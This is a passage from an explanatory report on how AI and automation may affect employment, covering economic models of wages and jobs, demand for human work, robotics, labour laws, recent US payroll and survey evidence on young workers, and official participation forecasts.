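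A wage ceiling would also stop mass resignations from raising pay and drawing people back to work. If all the drivers in the example quit, their employers would buy compute at $12 for each hour of driving rather than offer drivers more than that. Pay could rise somewhat only in supplementary work, where it starts below the ceiling.

Real reservation wages are more complicated than the formula in the example. Lottery winners often keep working after receiving enough money to stop, which suggests that many people's reservation wages rise more slowly with income than the formula implies. Thompson and colleagues note that people whose basic needs are met may look for work that lets them create or learn, and they might accept very low pay for it.

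Policy could matter as much as technology. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar imagines a government rich enough to give everyone a million dollars a year. He expects that fewer people would work if the money came without conditions, but that a great many would work 40 hours a week if the payment required it. In the long run, he expects participation to fall mainly because people will be able to afford not to work, rather than because they can't find work.

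### When some workers leave before machines can do everything

People can drop out of the labour force well before full automation. *Why AI Advancements May Push Some Workers Out of the Labor Force* (Leukhina, 2026), a post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses a simple model of comparative advantage in which AI makes skilled workers extremely productive across a wide range of activities rather than replacing them. In the long run, this could make some forms of labour obsolete.

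The wage ceiling helps explain how that could happen. Suppose an engineer with a team of AI-guided robots can either earn $100 or clean 20 rooms in an hour. Cleaning a room costs her $5 in lost earnings, so she will not pay a cleaner more than that. A cleaner who manages one room an hour can therefore earn at most $5 an hour. If he needs at least $8 an hour to make the job worthwhile, he leaves the labour force, and the engineer uses her robots to clean the rooms instead.

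*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, predicts employment using a model in which AI learns from workers, raises their productivity and displaces them if they and their employers fail to agree on new terms. With figures chosen to match the US economy, productivity triples and employment falls by 23%, half of it within five years. The full fall would lower the US employment rate from 59.3% to about 46%, roughly Italy's current rate. The model can also settle into a state in which AI improves without limit and employment rises.

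### Fewer jobs at the same pay

Pay might also hold up for those who still have jobs while the number of jobs shrinks. This is a result in Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. They treat a job as a bundle of core tasks and assume that it needs a person as long as machines cannot do at least one of them. If machines can do a share *a* of all tasks, and a job has *n* core tasks drawn at random, then

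chance that the job still needs a person = 1 − *a*ⁿ

Jobs can therefore last much longer than tasks:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Jobs left with 1 core task each | With 5 core tasks | With 20 core tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

If every job had five core tasks, employment would fall from 60% of adults to 20% once machines could do 92% of tasks. If every job had 20, the same fall would happen at 98%. Employment would hardly fall for a long time and then drop steeply, so decades of steady employment would be a poor guide to what comes next. The formula assumes that no new kinds of job appear and that the tasks in a job are unrelated. If a job's tasks are similar, machines will probably become able to do them at about the same time, and the job will disappear sooner.

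Near full automation, total labour income and the number of jobs shrink at the same rate as the remaining human tasks, so average pay per job does not depend on that rate. If 1,000 jobs pay a total of $50 million and the remaining tasks halve, 500 jobs pay $25 million, still an average of $50,000. The average rises if AI also makes people better at those tasks, or if investment gives them more to work with. Average pay can grow without limit while total labour income falls to zero.

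This does not mean that workers in general would be well paid. Edhan and Hellman add that if the supply of labour stays constant, the return per unit of labour falls to zero, because a vanishing income is spread over the same number of people. Their average is high only because it excludes everyone without a job. They don't explain what stops those people from offering to do the remaining jobs for less. The jobs might require scarce skills or licences, or the jobless might have enough income that they don't want to compete. Otherwise, competition would drive pay down towards what the unemployed would accept.

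Mass job loss could at first slow automation, because workers' savings help pay for new machines. Edhan and Hellman focus on what they call *breakaway*, the point at which the savings of those who own machines and AI are enough to finance further automation. An economy could reach breakaway even while the latest machines were lowering output, if they moved enough income from workers to owners. After that, automation would have enough funding to continue even as employment fell.

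## Work that may stay with people

Employers may go on hiring people for work that machines are able to do. Customers may want a person, a machine for the job may cost too much, or the law may require a human. The number of jobs depends on how much of a country's income pays for human work and on how well that work pays:

share of adults with jobs = share of national income paid to workers ÷ (average pay ÷ average income per adult)

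If 10% of national income pays for human work, and workers earn the average income per adult, 10% of adults have jobs. If the share is 20% and workers earn half that average, 40% of adults have jobs.

| Share of income paid to workers | Employment if pay equals average income | If pay is half of it | If pay is a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
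| 20% | 20% | 40% | 80% |

The formula is true by definition. In rich countries today, workers receive roughly 60% of income and roughly 60% of adults work, so average pay is close to average income per adult.

The last two columns are possible only if people will work for much less than the average income, which depends on who owns the machines. In the earlier example, a woman who had to choose between 40 hours a week and no job took the job only if it paid more than her other income. Suppose workers receive 10% of national income and all adults share the other 90% equally. A full-time job then has to pay at least 90% of the average income to attract anyone like her, so at most 11% of adults can have one (10/90). For 20% of adults to work, workers would have to receive a sixth of national income. If only a few people owned the machines, everyone else would accept lower pay, and the same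 spending on wages would employ more of them.

### What people will pay for a human maker

In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person than by AI. They didn't have to spend any money, though, and experiments with real money give mixed results.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market in simple computer games with 1,025 Americans. Some designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. For comparison, an AI system also wrote instructions for the same agent. Buyers tried a game and named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it instead of a plain version. A random draw then set the price, so buyers had no reason to name a false figure.

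In the first round, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people. Games by 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also fetched less than the AI's. The AI's games led by 6.8 cents among buyers who did not know who had designed each game and by 6.0 cents among those who did, which is not a clear difference. Buyers did not favour the human games even when they knew that the designer would receive their money.

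This is close to the setting where a human premium is least likely, because buyers played for about a minute and never met the designer, who had also left the coding to AI. The result is a bad sign for people who design or illustrate for strangers, but it is weak evidence about nurses or live musicians.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, has found that people prefer human work in art. In *What will be scarce?*, he describes an experiment in which people bid for prints. A human-made print was worth 44% more as the only copy than as one of many, while an AI-made print was worth 21% more. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that bidders valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. Because the human print lost much of its value once there were many copies, the experiment is more encouraging for portrait painters and private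 tutors than for people who make goods in quantity.

Most of the evidence on in-person services is about what people approve of. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey by Friis and Riley in which 2,357 American adults rated jobs drawn from 940 occupations. They supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI, and 58% when asked to imagine AI that did the job better and more cheaply. The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports that about 12% of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits however good the AI was. But a parent who objects to a robot nursery might still use one if it costs a tenth as much as a nursery staffed by people.

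According to Imas, Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said that small details and hospitality kept customers in the shops.

### Whether richer customers would buy more human work

Imas expects spending to move towards what he calls the *relational sector*, goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. As machines make other things cheap, customers have money left over, like the villagers who bought boots and haircuts with the money they saved on food. He cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes, rather than changing prices, explain more than 75% of past shifts in spending between sectors. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the gap is much larger for restaurant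 meals, entertainment and education.

He also thinks the demand for exclusive things is hard to satisfy, because people want what others cannot have. In one of his experiments, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, would have no chance to get it.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human work could in theory dominate the economy. Suppose that a person's satisfaction from *K* units of machine-made goods and *L* units of human performance is

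satisfaction = 10 × (1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

In a simple example, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 points of satisfaction and human performance only 1, and prices reflect how much satisfaction one more unit adds. With one unit of each, people spend 9% of their money on human performance. If machine-made goods rise to five units while human performance stays at one, that share rises to 52%, and at ten units it reaches 99%. By then people have nearly all the satisfaction machines can provide, so more machine-made goods are worth almost nothing to them, while a concert ticket still has some value.

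Trammell doubts that this will happen, because inventors keep expanding what machines can offer. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and spending on singers stayed negligible. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US output, and the sector's wages come to less than 0.6% of output. At average pay, those wages would support jobs for fewer than one adult in 150.

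People's limited time also constrains demand for human performers. Someone who spends an evening at a play cannot spend it on something else, so even a free play has to compete with the best machine entertainment. Trammell points out that many passengers already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver. But he concedes that people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play far better.

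The main disagreement is over what the spending of the rich shows. Trammell cites Hubmer's finding that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. Yet labour's share of national income fell as the whole country grew richer, because new technology created more uses for machines. Comparing rich and poor households at one moment cannot show what people will buy once new products exist, which weakens Imas's argument from household spending.

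Imas replies that labour's share of income may well fall, and he claims only that the relational sector will stay substantial. He also thinks teachers, nurses and therapists are a better guide than singers. These occupations are large, but until recently no machine could do their work, so their size is little evidence of whether customers would pay extra for a person. Imas told Patel that nobody has collected the data needed to tell which jobs are relational. Researchers would have to offer customers the same service with and without a human and compare what they pay.

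### How many people do such work now

Imas puts employment in education, care, hospitality and similar services at nearly 50 million in the United States, or about 18% of adults. That figure covers whole industries, including hospital accountants and hotel laundry staff whom customers never meet. A narrower estimate counts only occupations in which the customer deals with the worker in person and may care that the worker is human. The figures are rounded from official counts of recent years:

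| Occupations | US workers (millions) |
|---|---|
| Teachers, lecturers and teaching assistants | 7 |
| Nurses and nursing assistants | 5 |
| Home and personal care aides | 4 |
| Doctors, therapists, counsellors and social workers | 3 |
| Waiters, bartenders and restaurant hosts | 3 |
| Hairdressers, beauticians and fitness trainers | 1 |
| Childcare workers | 1 |
| Clergy, performers, athletes and artists | 1 |
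| Total | 25 |

This is about 9% of American adults. The list could reasonably include some shop assistants, lawyers and police officers, but it also counts many hours of work that customers would gladly leave to a machine. Imas gives the example of a doctor who spends much of the day on insurance forms and telephone calls. Patients might pay a human only for explaining the diagnosis and offering support.

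If all other jobs disappeared and these stayed as they are, between 9% and 18% of adults would have paid work, a small minority either way. For more than 20% of adults to stay employed, people's preference for human service would have to create new jobs as well as preserve these. If the 25 million workers earn two-thirds of the average income per adult, which is probably about right, their pay comes to 6% of national income. Employing 20% of adults at the same relative pay would take 13% of national income.

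### Physical work and the limits of robots

In Restrepo's model of full automation, labour's share of income falls towards zero even if people keep some supplementary work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one assumption by separating mental from physical tasks and assuming that physical ones take far more computing to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as walking and grasping, but do well at some things people find hard, such as mathematics.

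Suppose half of all spending always goes on physical work and half on mental work. If machines can do all the mental work but can never do the physical work, people do the physical work and receive half of national income, however much computing power grows. If machines can do the physical work too, but it takes much more computing to automate, people keep that share only for a time. In Bara's example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing to replace as an hour of mental work, and computing power grows by 22% a year. Computers take over the mental work after 11.5 years, which halves labour's share, and the physical work after 92 years, which reduces it to zero. If computing power doubled every year, computers would take over the physical work after 27 years.

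In the model, labour's share of income stays above zero permanently only if some essential physical task is impossible to automate or computing power stops growing. It is hard to argue that any such task is impossible to automate, since human bodies do these tasks on the energy from a few meals a day. The model better supports a long delay before these tasks are automated.

Robots' current abilities suggest that the delay is real but may be much shorter than 92 years. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed how well robots could do 14 tasks without human control. Robots were already delivering food and inspecting underwater pipes commercially, and warehouse robots could pick items of many shapes with over 99% reliability. In trials, robots could fold basic laundry and tidy a bedroom, but they were nowhere near assembling flat-pack furniture or cooking a simple meal.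 They typically took 3 to 10 times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain thought this slowness mattered less than the robots' difficulty with objects and places they had not trained on.

Robots have since improved at this. In September 2026 Figure, a Californian company, reported that its humanoid robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never been in (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and only a finished job counted as a success. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%. Because better data made most of the difference, automating physical work may not require the enormous growth in computing in Bara's example.

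The high cost of robots may not protect household workers for long either. Salvador reports that another company, 1X, is offering its home robot for $499 a month, which is less than $2 an hour if it works ten hours a day. Even if it took five times as long as a person, an hour's worth of human housework would cost about $8, less than most American cleaners earn. But a robot that fails at nearly half its chores cannot replace a cleaner, and 1X plans to have remote staff supervise the harder ones, which adds their wages to the cost. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) gives a much higher price for cleaning by a humanoid, €26 an hour.

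Few humanoid robots are at work yet. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, manufacturers shipped about 38,000 worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, and theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Black says in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (2026) that the high cost of robots from the American company Agility Robotics is still an obstacle to wide use. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) expects humanoid robots to arrive sooner than most people think, perhaps first in homes.

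Any delay in robots learning to do physical work matters a great deal for the employment rate. Roughly 60 million Americans, about 22% of adults, work in building, repair, factories, transport, cleaning, kitchens and hands-on care, though some of them also appear in the table above. Paid work could hardly shrink to a small minority of Americans until robots could do a good part of these jobs, unless people stopped wanting the work done or the workers could afford not to do it.

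### Laws that keep or create jobs

Licensing rules can reserve part of a job for people even after machines can do it. Machines can count, bottle and label pills, but American law still requires a licensed pharmacist to be responsible for dispensing them. The United States had about 210,000 pharmacists in 2000 and about 330,000 in 2023. Both the licensing requirement and growing demand for medicines contributed to this increase.

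The model in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) helps show how much protection such a rule gives. It divides a job into doing the work and checking it, and assumes that people keep some of the checking, partly because of licensing or legal liability. Suppose a pharmacist spends three-quarters of her time preparing medicines and a quarter checking them. If machines take over all the preparation and half the checking, each prescription needs only an eighth as much human labour. Pharmacies would then have to fill eight times as many prescriptions to employ the same number of pharmacists.

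Licensing can protect jobs from machines, but it also limits how many people hold them. Comparisons between American states suggest that licensing an occupation reduces the number of people in it by around a fifth.

Other rules require a human to be in charge, but those that people accept for the sake of safety are hard to defend once machines are safer. American airliners must have at least two pilots, although the autopilot handles most of a typical flight. The United States has about 100,000 airline pilots, so the rule may account for up to 50,000 jobs, or one in every 3,300 in the country. Many jets once carried a flight engineer too, but that job gradually disappeared after a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two people could fly the new airliners safely.

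Governments can also try to spread the remaining work among more people. France cut its standard working week from 39 to 35 hours around 2000. If the amount of work had been fixed, employers would have needed 11% more workers (39/35). The official estimate was about 350,000 extra jobs between 1998 and 2002, roughly 1.5% of employment, and some later studies found no effect. The government also cut payroll taxes for firms that adopted the shorter week, which may explain some of the new jobs. Most workers kept their monthly pay, so each hour of work cost employers more. That would give employers another reason to use machines that could do the same work.

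Public spending could support far more jobs than any of these rules. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which public services use more labour than private production, so labour's share of income rises as public services take a larger share of spending. If workers receive 20% of what people spend on private goods and 70% of what the government spends on services, labour's share rises from 30% to 40% when public services grow from a fifth of the economy to two-fifths. Automating public services would undo this, so the government would have to choose to keep hiring people.

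A job guarantee makes that choice explicit. From 2006, India's rural employment guarantee offered each rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. In 2023–24, about 60 million households took part, for an average of 52 days each. More than 80 million people, around 8% of Indian adults, did some of this work, but it added up to the equivalent of about 12 million full-time jobs, enough for just over 1% of adults.

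A highly automated economy could afford a much larger scheme. Employing one adult in five at half the average income would cost 10% of national income in wages, less than France or Italy spends on public pensions. A government that could tax the owners of machines could therefore keep paid work from becoming rare, if voters preferred jobs to unconditional payments. Kuwait has long made a similar choice, sharing much of its oil money through salaries.

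## What AI has done to employment so far

AI has not measurably lowered the share of Americans in work, according to the best evidence up to December 2026, and governments have not yet needed schemes to make up for jobs lost to it. But AI may well have changed who gets hired. Since capable chatbots appeared, employers have hired fewer young people for customer service, clerical work and other jobs that AI can partly do.

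### Comparing exposed jobs with the rest

Nobody records which jobs AI has replaced, so economists infer its effect by comparing occupations. They score each occupation for *exposure*, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up. Programmers and proofreaders score higher than roofers and dishwashers, for example. They then check whether employment grew more slowly in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

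Suppose call centres and care homes each employ 100 young people, and three years later call centres employ 90 and care homes 110. Call centres now employ 18% fewer young people than if they had grown as fast as care homes. But the ten people missing from call centres may be the ten added in care homes, in which case everyone still has a job. The comparison would then count each of those ten twice, as a loss in one occupation and a gain in the other. A large gap between occupations can therefore appear even if the share of people working has not fallen.

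Like the comparison of areas with many and few robots, this method misses anything that affects both sides alike, such as AI making every employer a little slower to hire.

### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. It follows a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

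Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10%. The exposed occupations therefore employ 19% fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no such gap. At ages 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

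Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. Employment at all ages rose by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

Their figures also give a rough upper limit on how much AI could have reduced employment so far. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. If AI caused the whole shortfall, the same happened across the country, and none of the young people who missed out on these jobs found other work, AI would have reduced total employment by about 1% and the employment rate by roughly 0.6 percentage points.

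Some details make AI a more likely cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to compare occupations by how people use it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks, but showed no consistent decline where they mostly ask for help. Among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed jobs as in others.

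### The same pattern in a national survey

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, so their staff may not be typical. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the government's monthly household survey instead. They had language models from three companies rate how exposed about 99,000 small tasks were to AI at four stages of the technology, from the years before chatbots to the AI agents of 2026. On their 100-point scale, the average occupation's exposure rose from 12 to 45.

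They then compared employment in about 450 occupations between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, allowing for workers' age, sex, race, schooling and region. The figures below show how employment changed for each extra 12 points of exposure, roughly the gap between the average office-support job and the average computer job.

| Group | Change in employment, approximate % | 95% margin of error |
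|---|---|---|
| All workers | −1.9 | ±2.8 |
| Under 30 | −8.2 | ±3.8 |
| Under 30, no degree | −9.8 | ±5.1 |
| Under 30, with a degree | −2.9 | ±6.8 |
| Aged 30 to 49, with a degree | +4.5 | ±4.2 |

The result for all workers is the most careful finding of "no effect" in recent American data, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect, because the survey is too small to distinguish a 2% fall from no fall. People under 30 are about a quarter of workers, so an 8% fall among them alone would lower the total by 2%, almost exactly the estimate in the top row.

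Office and administrative support accounts for 42% of the estimated decline in employment among the young, and customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter of the decline. Computer occupations account for only 2%, although public worry has centred on programmers and new graduates.

The timing is less certain. The estimated decline among under-30s was about 3% over the three years to late 2025, which is within the margin of error, and about 8% over the three years to early 2026. AI agents were spreading at work by then, but such a large change in one quarter may be partly sampling noise.

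Studies from other countries have mostly found smaller effects. Dominski and colleagues cite three studies, based on Nordic government records, that found little effect on young workers. In an earlier Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours, and found average effects close to zero. The Danish data predate AI agents, so that study cannot show whether the newest systems have changed anything.

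### What else changed after 2022

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and could have slowed hiring on their own. But construction and other trades most affected by high rates have little exposure to AI, so higher rates should have narrowed the gap between exposed and other jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers stays at 18 percentage points.

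Earlier over-hiring explains more of the decline. In a longer set of ADP records, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, 13 of which only reversed the pandemic boom. But that gain was gone by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years afterward.

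Schooling is the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and adjusting for this halves the 18-point gap to 9 points. If pandemic-era graduates learned less, the smaller figure is more accurate. But if AI is good at precisely what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Dominski and colleagues adjust for schooling in their main comparison and still find a clear decline, which counts against schooling being the whole explanation.

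Remote work may also have contributed to the decline among young workers, since firms may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. It explains little of the decline in the ADP records, but controlling for it in the household survey removes up to half.

Lower immigration could hide an effect of AI. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Digging deeper into declining labor force participation* (2025), unauthorized immigrants make up an estimated 26% to 30% of workers in farming and construction, which are among the jobs least exposed to AI. If some of them leave the country, employment falls in the occupations used as the baseline, and exposed jobs look better by comparison.

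Changes in how a survey represents the population can also distort results. In the Census Bureau's large yearly survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by only 2 points from 2022 to 2024, within the margin of error, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The Bureau had just changed its method of estimating migration, which changed the weight given to each respondent. Without those weights, the figure is nearly 5 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that some young people may have found work at firms outside their ADP sample.

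None of these rival explanations fully accounts for the gap, but together they leave its size uncertain, and neither research team claims to have isolated the effect of AI.

### Slower hiring instead of layoffs

A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone by replacing only some of the people who leave, much as English bootmaking shrank when young men stopped joining it. The loss falls on people who would have got the unfilled jobs, many of them young. It is hard to see in unemployment figures by occupation because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so someone who has never worked in a call centre is not counted as an unemployed call-centre worker.

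Both American studies fit this account. In the ADP records, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, and this is at least as true of young people in exposed occupations as of others. A gap opened in hiring instead. Dominski and colleagues likewise found no rise in unemployment among people under 30 who had worked in exposed occupations, but they found a rise of about half a percentage point among graduates of all ages, so there have probably been some job losses as well.

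*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate of the total effect of slower hiring. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and a group called RAISE US extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar jobs to the present. That trend would have produced 33.4 million such jobs by now, but there are about 31.9 million. The researchers say the missing 1.5 million workers were never hired, rather than laid off. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average.

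White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 of the 1.5 million are jobs that would have been added if employment had kept growing on its earlier trend. The country's supply of workers grew faster before 2019, so employers might have struggled to stay on that trend even without AI. The researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring as possible causes.

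The shortfall equals about 0.5% of American adults, and the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. Some office sectors are also growing. Professional and business services gained 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

### Whether new jobs come later

Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that AI should be expected to eliminate jobs quickly and create them slowly, which would make early figures exaggerate the damage. Both work at micro1, an AI company. An established software firm can use AI to answer customers' questions as soon as the system is reliable, and then needs fewer support staff. An entrepreneur who uses AI to build a new product still has to test it, get approvals and find customers before hiring anyone.

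Their historical evidence comes from the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost about 1 million on balance. By 1998, firms founded since 1978 had 42% of all payroll jobs. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a firm can't have a net loss of jobs in the year it opens, and the figures are weak evidence about computers in particular.

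A comparison of 84 industries is more to the point. Esposito and Zhang measured how closely each industry's work matched the automation patents of the 1980s. The table shows the change in jobs that went with greater exposure (one standard deviation), as a percentage of the industry's employment in 1978:

| | Firms operating before 1977 | Firms founded since |
|---|---|---|
| By 1982 | −5.0 (±3.6) | +0.8 (±2.5) |
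| By 1998 | −9.4 (±12.9) | +5.9 (±14.1) |

Only the early loss at older firms is larger than its 95% margin of error. By 1998 the newer firms might have replaced all the lost jobs or none of them. The data therefore give much stronger support to the claim that losses come first than to the claim that new jobs follow.

Esposito and Zhang also built a model of the delay. In it, if AI suddenly becomes more efficient, paid hours fall by 4.6% at once and recover later. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours dip by only a quarter of one per cent and recover after about seven years. The model assumes that people always have to check the AI's output and that every product needs some hired staff to maintain it, so it doesn't cover AI that could do this work too. Even with these assumptions, the long-run level of hours depends on how much free time people want as they get richer.

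Job gains and losses up to early 2026 show no link with exposure to AI, at either old or new firms. The model predicts this for a technology that spreads gradually, but Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the figures would look the same if AI had no effect on employment. They cite studies in which business formation rose by 10% to 20% in industries where AI can do much of a founder's early work. Many new businesses never hire anyone, so this is at best weak evidence of future job growth.

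### The national totals

American unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Over the same year, labor force participation fell from 62.5% to 61.8%, and the employment rate from 59.6% to 59.3%.

Much of this is a change in the statistics. The St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* divides the fall in participation between December 2025 and June 2026 into three parts:

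| Source of the fall | Percentage points | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| New population estimates | 0.35 | 43% |
| Ageing during those months | 0.14 | 16% |
| Lower participation within age groups | 0.33 | 41% |

The new estimates gave more weight to age groups that work less. This would have lowered the employment rate by about as much as it lowered the participation rate, enough to explain the employment rate's fall of 0.3 points over the year. The share of adults with a job therefore probably changed very little during a year of rapid progress in AI.

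Employ America's *The labor force participation decline is mostly aging and elderly retirement* attributes most of the fall in participation between July 2025 and July 2026 to an older population. The two analyses disagree less than they appear to, because a calculation that does not separate out the new estimates would count their effect as ageing. Participation fell to 61.4% in July, the lowest since 1976 outside the pandemic according to Axios' *Aging U.S. demographics jolt labor market data* (2026), but had partly recovered to 61.9% by October.

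Immigration affects the number of workers much more than the share of people who work. If a million adults left the country, 700,000 of them from the labour force, the labour force would shrink by 0.4% but participation would fall by only about 0.03 percentage points. The published labour force is about a million smaller than a year ago, although the adjusted series mentioned earlier shows it growing. *The Decline in the US Labor Force* (2026), a brief from the policy research group NFAP, reports a fall of 919,000 between January 2025 and August 2026. It attributes the fall partly to the Trump administration's policies and partly to slower growth in the US-born workforce. By October the published total had regained nearly all of the 919,000.

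Economists interviewed for Marketplace's *Unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) mostly cite retirement, slower immigration and deportations. One of them, Jasmine Tucker, says lower immigration could also reduce work among citizens, because many childcare workers are immigrants and parents who can't find a nursery place stay at home. Gould, also quoted there, suspects some people have given up looking for work or see no openings.

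Pay offers some support for her view. If workers had simply become scarce, employers would have had to bid up wages. Instead, hourly pay rose by 3.0% in the year to November, less than the rise in prices of about 3.7%, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Weak demand for workers is therefore probably part of the explanation, though the totals can't show whether AI is weakening it.

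While the labour force barely grows, employers could hire very few people for years without unemployment rising, so a low unemployment rate is little reassurance. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that 47,000 new jobs a month, the recent average, is enough to keep unemployment steady when net immigration is near zero.

### What a sustained fall would look like

Some decline in the employment rate is likely even if AI has no effect. In *Trends in Labor Force Participation and Unemployment, 1976-2024*, Hornstein and Kudlyak (2026) forecast that over two decades the participation rate will fall by about 1.5 points and the unemployment rate by about 0.4 points, mainly because of trends such as ageing and longer schooling. Together, these changes would lower the employment rate by a little over one point, or 0.06 points a year. A fall of half a point a year would be eight times as fast. It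 would remove nearly 1.4 million people from employment each year, a large enough change to distinguish from sampling error.

Speed alone would not show that the fall was permanent. Prime-age participation fell for 16 years after 1999 and then recovered most of the loss. A convincing pattern would be a prime-age employment rate that fell by half a point or more a year for several years while the economy grew, and did not recover when demand was strong. Other figures should move with it if AI were the cause:

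| Measure | Latest reading | What would point to a sustained fall |
|---|---|---|
| Prime-age employment rate | 80.7% in November 2026 | Falls for several years while output grows |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Up about 10% since late 2022 at ages 35 to 49 | Falls, as it has at ages 22 to 25 |
| Workers leaving or losing exposed jobs | Less common than in 2022 | Layoffs rise and stay high |
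| Young people's work in less exposed jobs | Has offset most of their losses | Stops growing while exposed jobs shrink |
| Hourly pay after inflation | Down about 0.7% in a year | Keeps falling along with employment |

Changes in pay would help show why people were leaving work. Pay would tend to rise if they were leaving because they could afford to, and to fall if machines were displacing them.

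Any harm to employment from AI would probably appear first among young workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure to AI as new payroll data arrive. The people who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared are now in their late twenties, and those who missed out on a first office job may have started in other work. Young women found other work within a few years after telephone exchanges were automated, but many daughters and granddaughters of hand spinners did not after hand spinning disappeared.

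## Forecasts of how many people will work

Official forecasters expect the share of American adults who work to fall slowly as the population ages, and economists who allow for AI expect a somewhat larger fall. Neither group expects the share to drop to anywhere near one in five. A few entrepreneurs and scholars expect most paid work to end, but they rarely say what share of adults would still have a job.

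### Official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a participation rate of 61.1% in 2034, according to *Question #4 for 2026* (2025), a post on the economics blog Calculated Risk. That is 0.7 percentage points below the rate in November 2026, and the Bureau attributes the decline to demographics. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, expects about 62.2% in 2050, slightly above today's rate.

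Agencies usually project employment by estimating what share of people of each age and sex will work and multiplying by the expected size of each group. This method accounts well for ageing, but it doesn't capture a technology's effect on how many 40-year-olds have jobs until that effect appears in the data. The official projections are therefore weak evidence that AI will have little effect on employment.

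### A survey of economists and AI experts

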